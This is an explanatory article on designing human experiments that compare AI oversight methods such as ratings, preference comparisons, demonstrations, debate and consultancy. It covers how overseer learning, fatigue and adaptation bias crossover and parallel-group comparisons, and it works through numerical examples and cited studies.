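# Comparing AI oversight methods in human experiments when the overseers learn, tire and adapt

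## What is compared, and how a changing overseer distorts it

Developers of AI systems depend on people to tell good behaviour from bad. People rate a chatbot's answers, pick the better of two, show a robot how to do a job, or read a debate between two models and decide which is right. Developers use these judgements to train many systems and to check finished ones. The judgements get harder as systems take on work that people cannot easily verify. Researchers in "scalable oversight" look for procedures that let a person judge such work anyway.

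An overseer is the person who judges, corrects or trains an AI system in a study. An oversight method is the procedure and interface that person uses. To learn which method works better, researchers compare the results people get with each. Taylor, Nissen and colleagues (2021) observed in *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* that researchers, themselves included, had almost always set out to show that one particular kind of guidance helps, and had rarely asked which kind works best in which situation.

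These comparisons use people to measure the methods, and people change between the first question and the fiftieth. They get better at the job, get bored, and get used to the system. If the method changes over the same period, it is very easy to mistake the effects of these changes for an effect of the method.

### The methods

Several oversight methods come from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect reward. With evaluative ratings, the overseer scores one piece of behaviour at a time, using anything from a thumbs-up to a mark out of ten. With preference comparisons, the overseer picks the better of two pieces of behaviour. Both methods can use much the same footage. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) followed the set-up of an earlier preference study but had people mark single short video clips as good or bad instead of choosing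 between two. With demonstrations, the overseer performs the task and the agent imitates. With action advice, the overseer names a better action than the one the agent took or is about to take.

Other methods help a person judge an answer that would be hard to check alone. With AI-written critiques, a model describes the faults it finds in an answer, and the overseer reads them before judging. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the overseer decides which is right. In consultancy, one model argues for one answer and the overseer decides whether to believe it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debate and consultancy in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, and the consultancy sessions ran for the same number of rounds.

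Some of these names have more than one meaning. In the usual form of consultancy, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it, the experimenter tells the consultant which answer to defend and arranges for that answer to be right half the time. In "open" consultancy, the model defends the answer it would itself give. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats the open form as the cleaner baseline, because making a consultant argue for an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy look artificially weak. Debate may therefore beat one form but not the other. "Critique" can mean a model's written objections, but Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, use it for a good-or-bad mark that a person gives, which is a kind of rating.

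### Three ways an overseer changes

Overseers learn several things at once. They learn the task, such as what a false claim about the subject tends to look like, or what counts as a safe landing in a flight game. They learn the interface, such as how to steer a robot arm from a keyboard. They also learn the method, so a judge who has read ten debates has probably picked up a few of the debaters' tricks. The difference matters for a comparison because knowledge of the task helps under whichever method comes next, and knowledge of the interface helps if the next method uses the same one, but skill at reading debates may be of little use to someone rating video clips.

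Overseers also tire. Their attention drifts, and they answer faster and check less. How quickly they tire may depend on the method, because each method involves different work. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, had 144 people use four kinds of feedback, half of them on a lunar-landing game and half on image captions. In both tasks, marking the part of the video or image that best supported a judgement took more mental effort than giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or than supplying one's own example. They measured effort over five questions per method, and fatigue over an hour could differ, but the result is a reason not to assume that overseers tire at the same rate under every method.

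Overseers usually learn and tire at the same time, so their scores show only the net effect. The glossary of McGraw Hill's *Research Methods in Psychology* defines practice effects as the sum of gains from familiarity and losses from things like boredom. A flat score across a session is equally consistent with an overseer who is not changing and one who gained six points from practice and lost six to fatigue.

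An overseer who adapts to the agent may give the same behaviour a different mark, even without becoming more skilled or more tired. For example, someone who has just watched a robot drop six cups may be happier to see it only chip the seventh than someone who has watched it work flawlessly. Metz and colleagues note that people adjust their feedback to how they see the agent act, and may judge the same behaviour differently early and late in the process. Demonstrations can be affected too. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as independent of any particular run by the agent, but Metz and colleagues point out that in practice people often demonstrate in response to what they have recently seen the agent do. These effects are much harder to untangle when the agent is also learning.

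### Periods, sequences and designs

Most of the vocabulary for handling these changes comes from clinical trials. A period is one block of a study in which an overseer uses one method. A sequence is the order in which one overseer uses the methods, so a person who uses method A and then method B has the sequence AB.

In a parallel-group design, researchers compare separate groups of overseers, each using only one method. Carro and colleagues had each participant judge a single debate, so that judging one debate could not affect how they judged another. In a crossover design, each overseer uses several methods in a randomly assigned order. Each person then serves as their own point of comparison, as *Registration of phase 3 crossover trials on ClinicalTrials.gov* puts it, so differences between sharp and careless overseers don't distort the comparison of methods. According to *Design, Analysis,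 and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2015), a crossover trial in theory matches the precision of a parallel-group trial with half the participants, and often with fewer.

The drawback is that time now passes between one method and the next. A period effect is a change between periods that is the same whichever method is in use. A practice effect is a change in performance that comes from having done the task before. Practice and tiredness can both cause period effects, as can anything outside the study that affects everyone at once. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (McKenzie, Taljaard and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of influenza, which varies with the season however well a treatment works. It counts learning as a period effect when people improve similarly under each treatment, so improvement that favours one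 method is a different problem.

Carryover is the effect of an earlier method on performance under a later one. In medicine, for example, one drug may still be in the blood when the next is given. In oversight, a judge might develop a habit of suspicion from reading debates and then apply it when working alone. Unlike a period effect, carryover depends on which method came first.

Sources define these effects differently. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Carryover Effects and Counterbalancing* (2015) counts practice and fatigue as carryover. Li and colleagues use "period effect" to mean that a treatment's benefit itself changes over time. The economist John List's *The Experimentalist Looks Within* (2025) gives two assumptions that must hold before a researcher can trust a comparison within the same person. The first is "temporal stability", meaning that a person's result does not depend on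 when the researcher measures it, and the second is "causal transience", meaning that it does not depend on which other treatments that person receives. An overseer who learns or tires violates the first assumption, and carryover violates the second.

### A worked example

Suppose that overseers answer 60% of questions correctly when working unaided, which is method B. Method A, such as debate, truly adds 8 percentage points. Everyone gains 6 points in the second period, whichever method they use, because they know the task by then. There is no carryover. Each overseer uses both methods, and the researcher subtracts the score under B from the score under A.

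| Order for all overseers | First period | Second period | Apparent advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A: 60 + 8 = 68 | B: 60 + 6 = 66 | 2 points |
| B, then A | B: 60 | A: 60 + 8 + 6 = 74 | 14 points |

The true advantage of A is 8 points in both rows, but a researcher who runs A first measures an advantage of 2 points, and one who runs B first measures 14. In general, if the true advantage is *t* and the period effect is *p*, running A first gives *t* − *p* and running B first gives *t* + *p*. If the period effect were 10 points instead of 6, running A first would make B look better, with 68 for A against 70 for B.

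A study that tests A first understates A's advantage only if learning outweighs tiring. If overseers instead lose 6 points in the second period, the apparent advantages in the two rows swap. Testing A first now gives 68 for A and 54 for B, an apparent advantage of 14 for A, while testing B first gives 60 for B and 62 for A, an advantage of 2.

The researcher also cannot recover the right answer from the scores afterwards. The A-first study yields two averages, 68 and 66, which depend on three unknowns: the unaided accuracy at the start, the effect of A and the period effect. The true values (60, 8 and 6) fit these averages exactly, but two other sets fit equally well. One is 66, 2 and 0, which would mean that A barely helps and nobody learns anything. The other is 70, −2 and −4, which would mean that A does harm and people tire. No analysis of the two averages can show which set is true,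 because every score under A comes from the first period and every score under B from the second.

### Why more overseers do not help

Recruiting more people reduces chance variation, but it doesn't remove the error here, which has nothing to do with chance. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, explains the difference in its handbook for reviewers (2017). Imprecision is random error, which makes repeated studies scatter around an answer, while bias is systematic error, which makes them wrong on average.

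Suppose that in the A-first study the difference between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of 15 points across people, a figure invented for illustration. With 16 overseers and an observed difference of exactly 2 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to 10, which includes the true value of 8. With the same observed difference, the interval is about −1 to 5 for 100 overseers and about 1 to 3 for 900. The two larger studies exclude the true value, and the largest would look like the most convincing evidence of the three. Adding overseers doesn't reduce the 6-point error, because each new person also uses A before B and so has the same error.

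Experimental psychologists have long known this. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, imagined a researcher who tests people on a motor skill under three levels of noise, one level per day and in the same order for everyone. Greenwald warned that the results would be seriously misleading if people improved with practice, as is likely.

Varying the order in which overseers use the methods does help. If half the overseers, chosen at random, use A first and the other half use B first, the two halves show advantages of 2 and 14, which average 8. *Within-subjects vs. Between-subjects Designs* (MacKenzie, 2013) describes this two-group arrangement, known as counterbalancing, as the usual remedy for learning in studies of computer interfaces. A parallel-group study, in which everyone works for just one period, also gives an advantage of 8, with one group scoring 68 and the other 60. The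 average of 2 and 14 is correct only because the example assumes that everyone gains the same 6 points and that there is no carryover, which may not be true of real overseers.

Some published studies of human feedback fix the order in which participants use the methods, and others vary it. In the user study for *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), every participant gave 25 demonstrations and then 25 comparisons, with rewards in both parts that depended on the colours of tiles in a small grid. That order is fine for collecting both kinds of data, but anyone using it to show that people are more reliable at comparing than at demonstrating would have to rule out the effects of 25 rounds of practice with the tiles and any tiredness that followed. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) also had each person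 train a robot in two ways, one from demonstrations alone and one that added preferences. It gave people time to get used to the keyboard controls beforehand, and still varied which system came first, because familiarity with the controls might otherwise have favoured the second.

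## How fast overseers learn and tire

The 6-point gain in the worked example is invented. Real gains depend heavily on the method. The most useful measurements come from studies in which people teach robots by demonstration, because researchers can score the teacher by what the robot learns. The evidence on tiring is thinner, and much of it comes from people labelling text.

### Learning to teach a robot

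*Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) reports two experiments with people with no background in robotics. In the first, 30 people taught a small robot arm to get through a maze by gripping its end and guiding it. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a start zone, which the researchers checked at 140 points. They scored each person on "teaching efficiency", the share of those points from which the robot succeeded, divided by the number of demonstrations. A teacher whose robot succeeded from 90% of the points after nine demonstrations would score 10%.

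Everyone taught the robot the maze under three conditions: no feedback, a screen showing which starting points the robot could now handle, and the same screen plus rules about where to demonstrate next. Median efficiency was 7.6%, 13.4% and 14%, respectively. Sena and Howard call the rise from 7.6% to 13.4% an improvement of about 180%, but 13.4 is about 1.8 times 7.6, so the improvement is 76%.

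The order of the conditions is a bigger problem. Sena and Howard describe them as successive phases and don't mention varying the order, so people apparently saw the screen only after practising without it. Some of the 76% may be due to that practice. The near-tie between the last two conditions is just as hard to interpret, since the rules may have been useless, or growing boredom may have offset their benefit.

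The second experiment avoided this problem because each person received only one kind of feedback. Four groups of nine workers from a plant nursery taught a larger arm to pick plants out of a 100-plant tray. Each person taught the robot three times, starting from scratch each time, for up to 15 minutes. One group saw the robot perform only after the session ended. Another watched it repeat each demonstration, and a third chose which plants to test it on. The last group watched it try the same five plants, in the corners and centre of the tray, after every demonstration.

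Sena and Howard expected people to improve from run to run but found no overall improvement. Their averages for each group look quite different. The middle column is calculated from the overall and third-run averages they report.

| Feedback during teaching | Efficiency, first two runs | Efficiency, third run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 11.4% |
| Robot repeats the demonstration | 14.9% | 11.9% |
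| Teacher chooses the tests | 16.2% | 13.7% |
| Five fixed tests | 21.8% | 27.0% |
| All four groups | 16.6% | 16.0% |

The five-test group improved while the others slipped, and the difference between the groups' trends was statistically significant (p = 0.018). With nine people per group, the separate declines could easily be due to chance. In the first run, the five-test group was not reliably better than the groups that saw repeats or chose their own tests, but by the third it was ahead of all the others, so stopping after one run would have led to a different conclusion.

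The efficiency measure is also biased toward people who give few demonstrations. Each test took about 25 seconds, so the five-test group spent around two minutes watching after every demonstration and had less time to teach. People learned to teach more with each demonstration, but their robots didn't cover more of the tray. Sena and Howard counted 827 plant positions that the five-test group's robots had still not learned, against 499 for the group with no feedback.

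### Whether the skill lasts

*Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (Zhu, Sun and Howard, 2024) tested whether people still teach robots well after guidance stops. The researchers ran one experiment with a simulated arm and another with a physical arm, each with 32 new people. Everyone first taught the robot two movements unaided, then taught the first movement eight more times. During these eight rounds, a randomly chosen group saw arrows showing the best action beside their own, while a control group had no guidance. Finally, everyone taught both movements again without guidance. The researchers measured the gap between what the robot had learned and the correct settings.

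| Fall in the guided group's error | Simulated arm | Physical arm |
|---|---|---|
| Trained movement, guidance on | 69% | 88% |
| Trained movement, guidance off | 51% | about 76% |
| Untrained movement, guidance off | 50% | 77% |

Zhu and colleagues report an average improvement of 79% on the trained movement and 64% on the untrained one. The 79% averages the top row, so it describes people who could still see the arrows. The middle row is a better guide to what they had learned. (The 76% is not in the paper, but follows from the average changes it reports.)

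The control group taught the same movement just as often and hardly improved. On the simulated arm, their average error rose by 0.025 over the eight rounds, while the guided group's fell by 2.03. On the physical arm, the controls' error fluctuated. They had also watched the robot perform what they had taught it, so repeating the task and seeing the result were not enough. If the same holds for other kinds of oversight, people will learn from a method that shows them where they went wrong, but may not learn from one that only collects their judgements. It would then be wrong to assume, as in the worked example, that everyone gains the same amount whichever method they use.

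An earlier experiment had less consistent results. In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (Aoyama and Howard, 2021), 32 people taught a simulated pendulum by picking two points of its motion that would be informative to learn from. Some had one guided trial, in which they saw a score for their choice and could revise it. The quality of their choices rose by 0.39 during that trial, on a scale where 1 is best, while the control group's did not rise. When the guided group later taught the same skill without the score, their gain over the start was only 0.03, but on a second skill, for which they had received no guidance, it was 0.35. It is hard to explain why people would keep an improvement only for the skill they had not trained on, and with results this variable, one of the two findings may be due to chance. A single guided trial may also be too little for a lasting effect.

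In drug trials, researchers often use a washout, a gap between periods that lets the effects of the earlier treatment fade. Skill is less likely to fade during such a gap. Zhu and colleagues showed that people keep the skill when the guidance stops, but they describe no delay before their final tests and did not measure how much of the skill remains after a week. Still, someone who has worked out what a good demonstration looks like will probably remember it after a short break, so researchers can't count on a break to return overseers to where they started.

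### The shape of a practice curve

How long people keep improving matters as well as how much. If overseers stop improving after 15 questions, a short warm-up removes most of the problem, but if they improve for hundreds of questions it does not. Psychologists usually describe improvement with one of two curves. The power curve, in the form that *Learning to explore the structure of kinematic objects in a virtual environment* gives, is

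*T* = *A* + *B* × *N*^(−*C*)

*T* is the time a person takes on practice trial *N*. *A* is the floor, the time they would approach after endless practice. *B* is how far above the floor they are on the first trial, and *C* sets how quickly that excess shrinks. The exponential curve can use the same *A* and *B*:

*T* = *A* + *B* × e^(−*k*(*N* − 1))

Here *k* sets the speed of learning. On the exponential curve, a person removes the same share of the remaining excess on every trial, for example 20%. On the power curve, the share falls with practice and is roughly *C* divided by *N* at trial *N*. If *C* is 0.5, the share is about 5% at trial 10 and 0.5% at trial 100.

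Suppose two overseers both need 30 seconds for their first judgement and can never take less than 10 seconds. One follows a power curve with *C* = 0.5, and the other follows an exponential curve that removes 20% per trial.

| Trial | Power curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 4 | 20 seconds | 20.2 seconds |
| 16 | 15 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| 64 | 12.5 seconds | 10.0 seconds |

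After four trials, these two people are indistinguishable. After 16, the exponential learner has almost stopped improving, while the power learner still has a quarter of the original excess time to lose. If the main study began at that point, the power learner would keep getting faster, which would make whichever method came later look quicker.

### Why the average curve may fit nobody

Newell and Rosenbloom argued in 1981 that improvement with practice follows a power law, and several theories of skill adopted it. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort disputed this in 2000 after reanalysing 40 data sets covering 475 people. An exponential curve fit better in more than 80% of individual cases, according to *On the time course of short-term forgetting*. Averaging the data across people had favoured the power curve.

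For example, two learners both start 20 seconds above their floor. One removes half of the remaining excess on each trial and the other removes 5%, so both follow exponential curves. Their average excess drops from 20 to 14.5 seconds after one trial, a fall of 27.5%. After ten trials, the fast learner has almost no excess left, so the average falls by only about 5% per trial. The average therefore seems to slow down as a power law would, although neither person's rate has changed.

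Sudden insights can also average out to a smooth curve. For example, 16 judges might each score 50% until they notice a trick that false answers rely on, and 80% from then on. If eight notice it after the first block of questions, four after the second, two after the third and one after the fourth, the group's average over five blocks is 50%, 65%, 72.5%, 76.3% and 78.1%. This looks like steady learning with diminishing returns, even though each judge who improves jumps straight from 50% to 80%.

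Real learners seem to change in stages. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 individual curves from four cognitive tasks, each with 500 measurements. Several power curves joined end to end described individuals better than a single one, even after a penalty for the extra complexity. At a join, people typically got worse briefly and then did better than before, as one would expect if they were switching to a better strategy. An overseer who is switching strategies could make a good oversight method look bad for a while.

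The dispute is no longer a choice between two curves. In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues point out that both curves require gains in speed to shrink steadily from the start, and that there are clear exceptions. In most of the kinds of task they examined, they found support for a "delayed exponential", in which fast improvement follows a slower start.

Dropout can also distort an average curve. In *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, average correctness rose from 65.6% on a student's first practice of a pitch to 70.4% on the fifth and 72.7% on the thirtieth. Only 11.8% of the practice records reached thirty repetitions, so some of the late gain may have come from weaker students stopping earlier.

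A warm-up whose length is based on a group learning curve may bore quick learners and still end before slow learners are ready. This is one reason to train each person to a set standard instead.

### Watching for rare mistakes

Psychologists have studied tiring most directly in monitoring tasks. People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes, a decline called the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They began to miss more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Checking an AI system that is usually right is similar. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning using a mood and fatigue-aware Recommender* (2025) cites work by Caldwell and co-authors that links fatigue to poorer attention, slower reactions and more errors of judgement, and notes that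 repetitive tasks can make fatigue worse. Reading a debate is more varied than watching a dial, so the half-hour figure may not apply to it.

Overseers may miss more mistakes because their attention is flagging or because they want stronger evidence before rejecting an answer. The second can be reasonable for an overseer who has just approved 90 good answers in a row. Counting false alarms helps to tell the two apart. If an overseer catches fewer mistakes and also raises fewer false alarms, they have probably become more reluctant to object. If they catch fewer mistakes but raise as many false alarms as before, they have become worse at telling good answers from bad.

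### Labels that drift over weeks

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. After a training round, the students worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets over roughly ten weeks. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, measured by a version of kappa on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from random labelling.

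The students also labelled faster over time, with the typical gap between labels falling from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, most clearly for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues read the longer runs as a sign of "autopilot" labelling.

Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but the study cannot separate it from other changes because every batch contained different tweets. If the labels in the finished data set came in random order, the average run of identical labels would already be about 1.6, because most tweets were neutral or negative. A batch with 55% neutral, 35% negative and 10% positive tweets would give about 1.8 with no loss of attention. The researchers checked tweet length and how clearly each tweet was in Setswana, and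 neither made much difference to agreement. They suggest that a better schedule would improve agreement on the same tweets, but they did not have the students relabel any of them.

The schedule also changed. The average time between the three students' labels for a tweet was under a day in the first two batches but over 20 days in the last, as exams approached. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when more than a day separated them. Students who worked at the same time may also have shared a room or recently discussed a hard case. Changes in the instructions are a less likely cause, since the paper describes a single set of written guidelines. Agreement did decline, but tired students, busier students and different tweets could all have contributed.

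### The same person, the same answer, a different score

When a person scores the same item more than once, any difference between the scores can't come from a change in content. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such repeats in PRISM, a data set of people's scores for chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

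The content stays the same within each of the 44 cases, but we can't tell from them whether anyone was tired. A person could change a score because of fatigue, a new standard, a mistake in entering it or having no real opinion about a greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether scores drifted with time or position in the session. They also picked the cases for being inconsistent, so the 44 can't be used to estimate how often people contradict themselves.

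Less consistent raters also seem to be more lenient. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. If tiredness makes people less consistent, it might also make them more lenient, but nobody has tested that link in these data.

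### A hypothesis about strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who rate chatbot answers under prolonged stress, or after reading a lot of distressing material, come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but no new data from human raters. Its evidence about working conditions comes mostly from content moderation, a related but different job.

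In their model, strain affects a share *f* of the judgements and raises the chance of preferring the comforting answer by δ, so the average preference shifts by *f* × δ. With illustrative values of 20% for *f* and 15 percentage points for δ, the shift is 3 points. Hiring more raters under the same conditions does not reduce this shift, just as it does not reduce an error from a fixed order. Shared conditions also make raters less informative as a group. If 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, they give only about as much information as 48 independent raters.

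Testing the hypothesis on people would require records of what each rater saw and when, which companies mostly keep private. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot on three public versions of one language model, but it would only check whether their measures of comforting language work. They say it would count against the hypothesis if preferences stayed stable once the analyst accounted for changes in topic, model version and instructions. This test is a sensible standard for any claim that raters have tired.

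### Telling learning from tiring

Learning and tiring can cancel out in an overseer's average accuracy, but scoring different kinds of question separately can reveal both. Suppose half the questions are hard and depend on knowing the subject, and half are easy enough that anyone paying attention gets them right. Suppose also that learning improves accuracy only on the hard questions and tiredness lowers it only on the easy ones.

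| Block | Hard questions | Easy questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 85% | 70% |
| 2 | 63% | 79% | 71% |
| 3 | 67% | 73% | 70% |
| 4 | 69% | 67% | 68% |

With 40 overseers answering ten questions per block, chance alone could easily move the last column by 2 points, so a researcher who looked only at that column would see no change. Real questions don't divide so neatly, but a few easy checks in each block take little time.

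Response times are hard to interpret without accuracy data, because practice and carelessness both make people faster. Someone who speeds up has probably learned if their accuracy holds, and is probably being careless if it falls. Getting slower and less accurate looks more like fatigue. In the Setswana study, the largest speed-up came between the first and second batches, while agreement was steady, so it looks like practice. Agreement fell most sharply after speed had levelled off, so response times alone would not have shown the decline.

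Showing overseers the same item early and late keeps its difficulty constant, but they may remember their first answer or have changed their standard. In *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues had 30 people teach a robot to catch a ball in a cup, either by giving each attempt one to five stars or by choosing the better of two attempts. Several of the star-raters (ten according to the paper's text, six according to a table) gave high marks to near misses until the robot first caught the ball, then reserved them for catches. These raters would have scored a near miss lower if they saw it again after the first catch, even if they were no more tired or skilled.

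Workload ratings, in which people report how demanding a task feels, can reveal when an overseer stays accurate only by trying harder, but they are not very sensitive. The robots that learned from choices first caught the ball after 19 attempts on average, against 36 for those that learned from stars, yet the two groups of teachers reported similar workloads. Hindemith and colleagues suspect that people didn't like to admit the task was demanding. Asking after every block would have shown whether the work became harder along the way, but they asked only once, after the teaching was over.

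## Choosing what to estimate and whether each person uses every method

An overseer's accuracy changes while they are still learning, so the difference between two methods depends on when a researcher measures it. Before choosing a design, the researcher has to define the target quantity, which is the exact difference the study will estimate, including the stage of practice. Some designs can't estimate certain target quantities, however many people take part.

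### First use, practised use and the time between

Performance at first use matters when people will judge only a few items, as customers do when a company asks them to rate a chatbot's answer. Performance after practice is a better target for staff who will check an AI system's work every day for a year. A team with high turnover may care most about average performance over a stated period, such as each person's first 500 judgements, because that average includes work done both before and after people become skilled.

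Most published results describe people who had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) classified 370 results from experiments on people making decisions with AI. For 272 of those results, participants got no feedback during the main task.

A researcher might also want to know how well overseers perform once they no longer have the method. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) treats this as a separate outcome from how well they perform with it. This would matter for a reviewer who normally reads AI-written critiques but sometimes has to work without them.

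Jiang and Ding (2025), in *Principled analysis of crossover designs*, give a notation that keeps such quantities apart. Write Y₁(A) for the average score that overseers would get in the first period if they all used method A. The effect at first use is then Y₁(A) − Y₁(B). Scores in the second period may also depend on the first method, so Y₂(BA) is the average second-period score after using B and then A. There are now two effects of using A instead of B:

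- Y₂(AA) − Y₂(AB), for people who started with A
- Y₂(BA) − Y₂(BB), for people who started with B

The number of effects doubles with each period, so comparing two methods over four periods involves 15 separate effects. Analysts usually reduce these to one by assuming that the methods used earlier don't affect later results and that the effect stays the same over time. Jiang and Ding point out that learning and adaptation can break the first assumption, and that fatigue and habituation can break the second.

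An employer whose staff will stick to one method needs to know Y₂(AA) − Y₂(BB), which compares people using A after practising A with people using B after practising B. In a crossover study with the sequences AB and BA, nobody uses the same method twice, so the study can estimate this difference only under further assumptions.

### Two learning curves that cross

Suppose people grasp method A at once and score 70% however long they use it. Method B is harder to learn. After *t* judgements, accuracy under B is

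80 − 20e^(−*t*/20)

which starts at 60% and climbs towards 80%. The average accuracy under B over all the judgements so far, treating practice as continuous, is

80 − (400/*t*)(1 − e^(−*t*/20))

| Judgements made | A | B at this point | B, average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 64.4% | 62.3% |
| 14 | 70% | 70.1% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 70% | 72.6% | 67.4% |
| 32 | 70% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| 60 | 70% | 79.0% | 73.7% |

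B overtakes A at about the 14th judgement, but its running average does not catch up until about the 32nd because it still includes the poor early scores. A researcher who collects 20 judgements per person and compares the averages finds A ahead by 2.6 points, while one who collects 60 finds B ahead by 3.7. Both results are correct for the period studied, and they conflict only if the researchers report that one method is better without specifying the period.

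A warm-up also changes the answer. If the first researcher discards 20 practice judgements and scores the next 20, B averages 75.3% and leads by more than 5 points. Discarding the practice judgements isn't neutral data cleaning, because it suits a study of practised overseers but is a poor choice for a study of first-time users.

### Accuracy for each hour of work

Methods also differ in how much time they take. Adjusting for this by counting correct judgements per hour rewards guessing, because someone who answers two-option questions at random every two seconds gets about 900 right in an hour.

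It is better to give each method the same number of hours and compare the quality of the finished set of judgements. Suppose that a judgement takes 20 seconds with A and 60 seconds with B. Three people can then judge a question with A in the same total time as one person using B. If each of the three is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority answer is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78.4%. One person using B averages 73.7% over the first 60 judgements, which is better than one person using A but worse than the majority of three. Once everyone has practised enough to reach 80% with B, one person using B is slightly more accurate than that majority.

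Voting helps much less if overseers make the same mistakes. Three overseers who all accept the same misleading answer are no better than one, so anyone who uses this argument should measure how often overseers' errors coincide.

### Good judgements and good agents

Researchers can score overseers' judgements against known answers, or train an agent on the judgements and score the agent. The two scores can favour different methods because training depends on the kind of mistakes overseers make as well as the number. For example, overseers using one method might get 20% of judgements wrong at random, while those using another get 10% wrong, always by approving confident false answers. The second group is more accurate, but an agent trained on its judgements can learn that confident false answers get approved, whereas the first group's random mistakes largely cancel out over many judgements.

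In 2026, Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues measured both in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*. They recruited 149 people to check written descriptions of short video clips, and analysed the 136 whose average scores were at least 60%. Each person used one of four methods: answering yes or no to whether the description was right, selecting the incorrect words, correcting those words, or writing free text. Participants had 30 minutes to check up to 100 clips, which the researchers divided into four blocks of 25.

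For the last three methods, the researchers split each description into parts, such as the action and the object, and scored the share the participant handled correctly. Yes/no answers received a score of 0 or 1. The main analysis covered only descriptions with at least one error, but Shahriari and colleagues report that including descriptions without errors did not change their conclusions.

Free text had the highest average over the session and led for the first three blocks, but in the fourth it fell below both error selection and error correction. This reverses the pattern in the invented example, since the more demanding method was ahead early and behind later. On this evidence, a company that asks each person for 50 descriptions might choose free text, while one that needs hours of steady work would have reason to consider the other two.

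The late drop has several possible explanations. Free-text writers also sped up until they were faster than the people making corrections, which fits fatigue or carelessness. However, they could score above 1 by adding accurate details that the description had left out, so their scores may have fallen because they stopped adding such details, not because they missed more errors. The mix of people may also have changed. The 136 participants should have produced 544 block averages, but the degrees of freedom in the statistical tests suggest that about 30 are missing. If slow participants ran out of time, the last block describes a faster group than the first.

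The researchers then used each kind of feedback to train two models that answer questions about video, and tested whether the models could tell accurate descriptions from inaccurate ones.

| Feedback used | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes/no | 80% | 65% |
| Error selection | 80% | 57% |
| Error correction | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

Free text ranks first for both models, but the test used only ten clips, so the smaller gaps mean little. The prompt also included the person's feedback with the description, apparently during both training and testing. A model given a person's answer of "no" could score well by repeating it. These figures may therefore reflect how well each model uses feedback more than how well it judges a clip alone.

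Even if the result is correct, it does not show which method an employer should choose. Shahriari and colleagues used the same clips for every method, but yes/no answers took much less time, so people could have covered more clips in the same hours. They did not compare models trained on early and late feedback, so nobody knows whether the drop in the fourth block would harm an agent. The ranking of methods can also change with how the developer processes the same feedback. When a language model rewrote people's word corrections as full sentences, Video-LLaVA's accuracy rose from 68% to 82%, above the result for free text.

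### How many people each design needs

Shahriari and colleagues used parallel groups, but having everyone use every method usually takes far fewer people. To see why, suppose *N* people take part and scores under either method have standard deviation σ.

In a parallel-group study, each group has *N*/2 people, so each group's average has variance 2σ²/*N*. The variance of the difference between the two averages is the sum:

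4σ²/*N*

In a crossover study, the researcher takes the difference between each person's two scores. Its variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between one person's scores under the two methods. Averaging over everyone gives

2σ²(1 − ρ)/*N*

In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Liu and Zhang (2026) derive formulas that allow for unequal groups and unequal spread, and that reduce to the two formulas above in the simple case.

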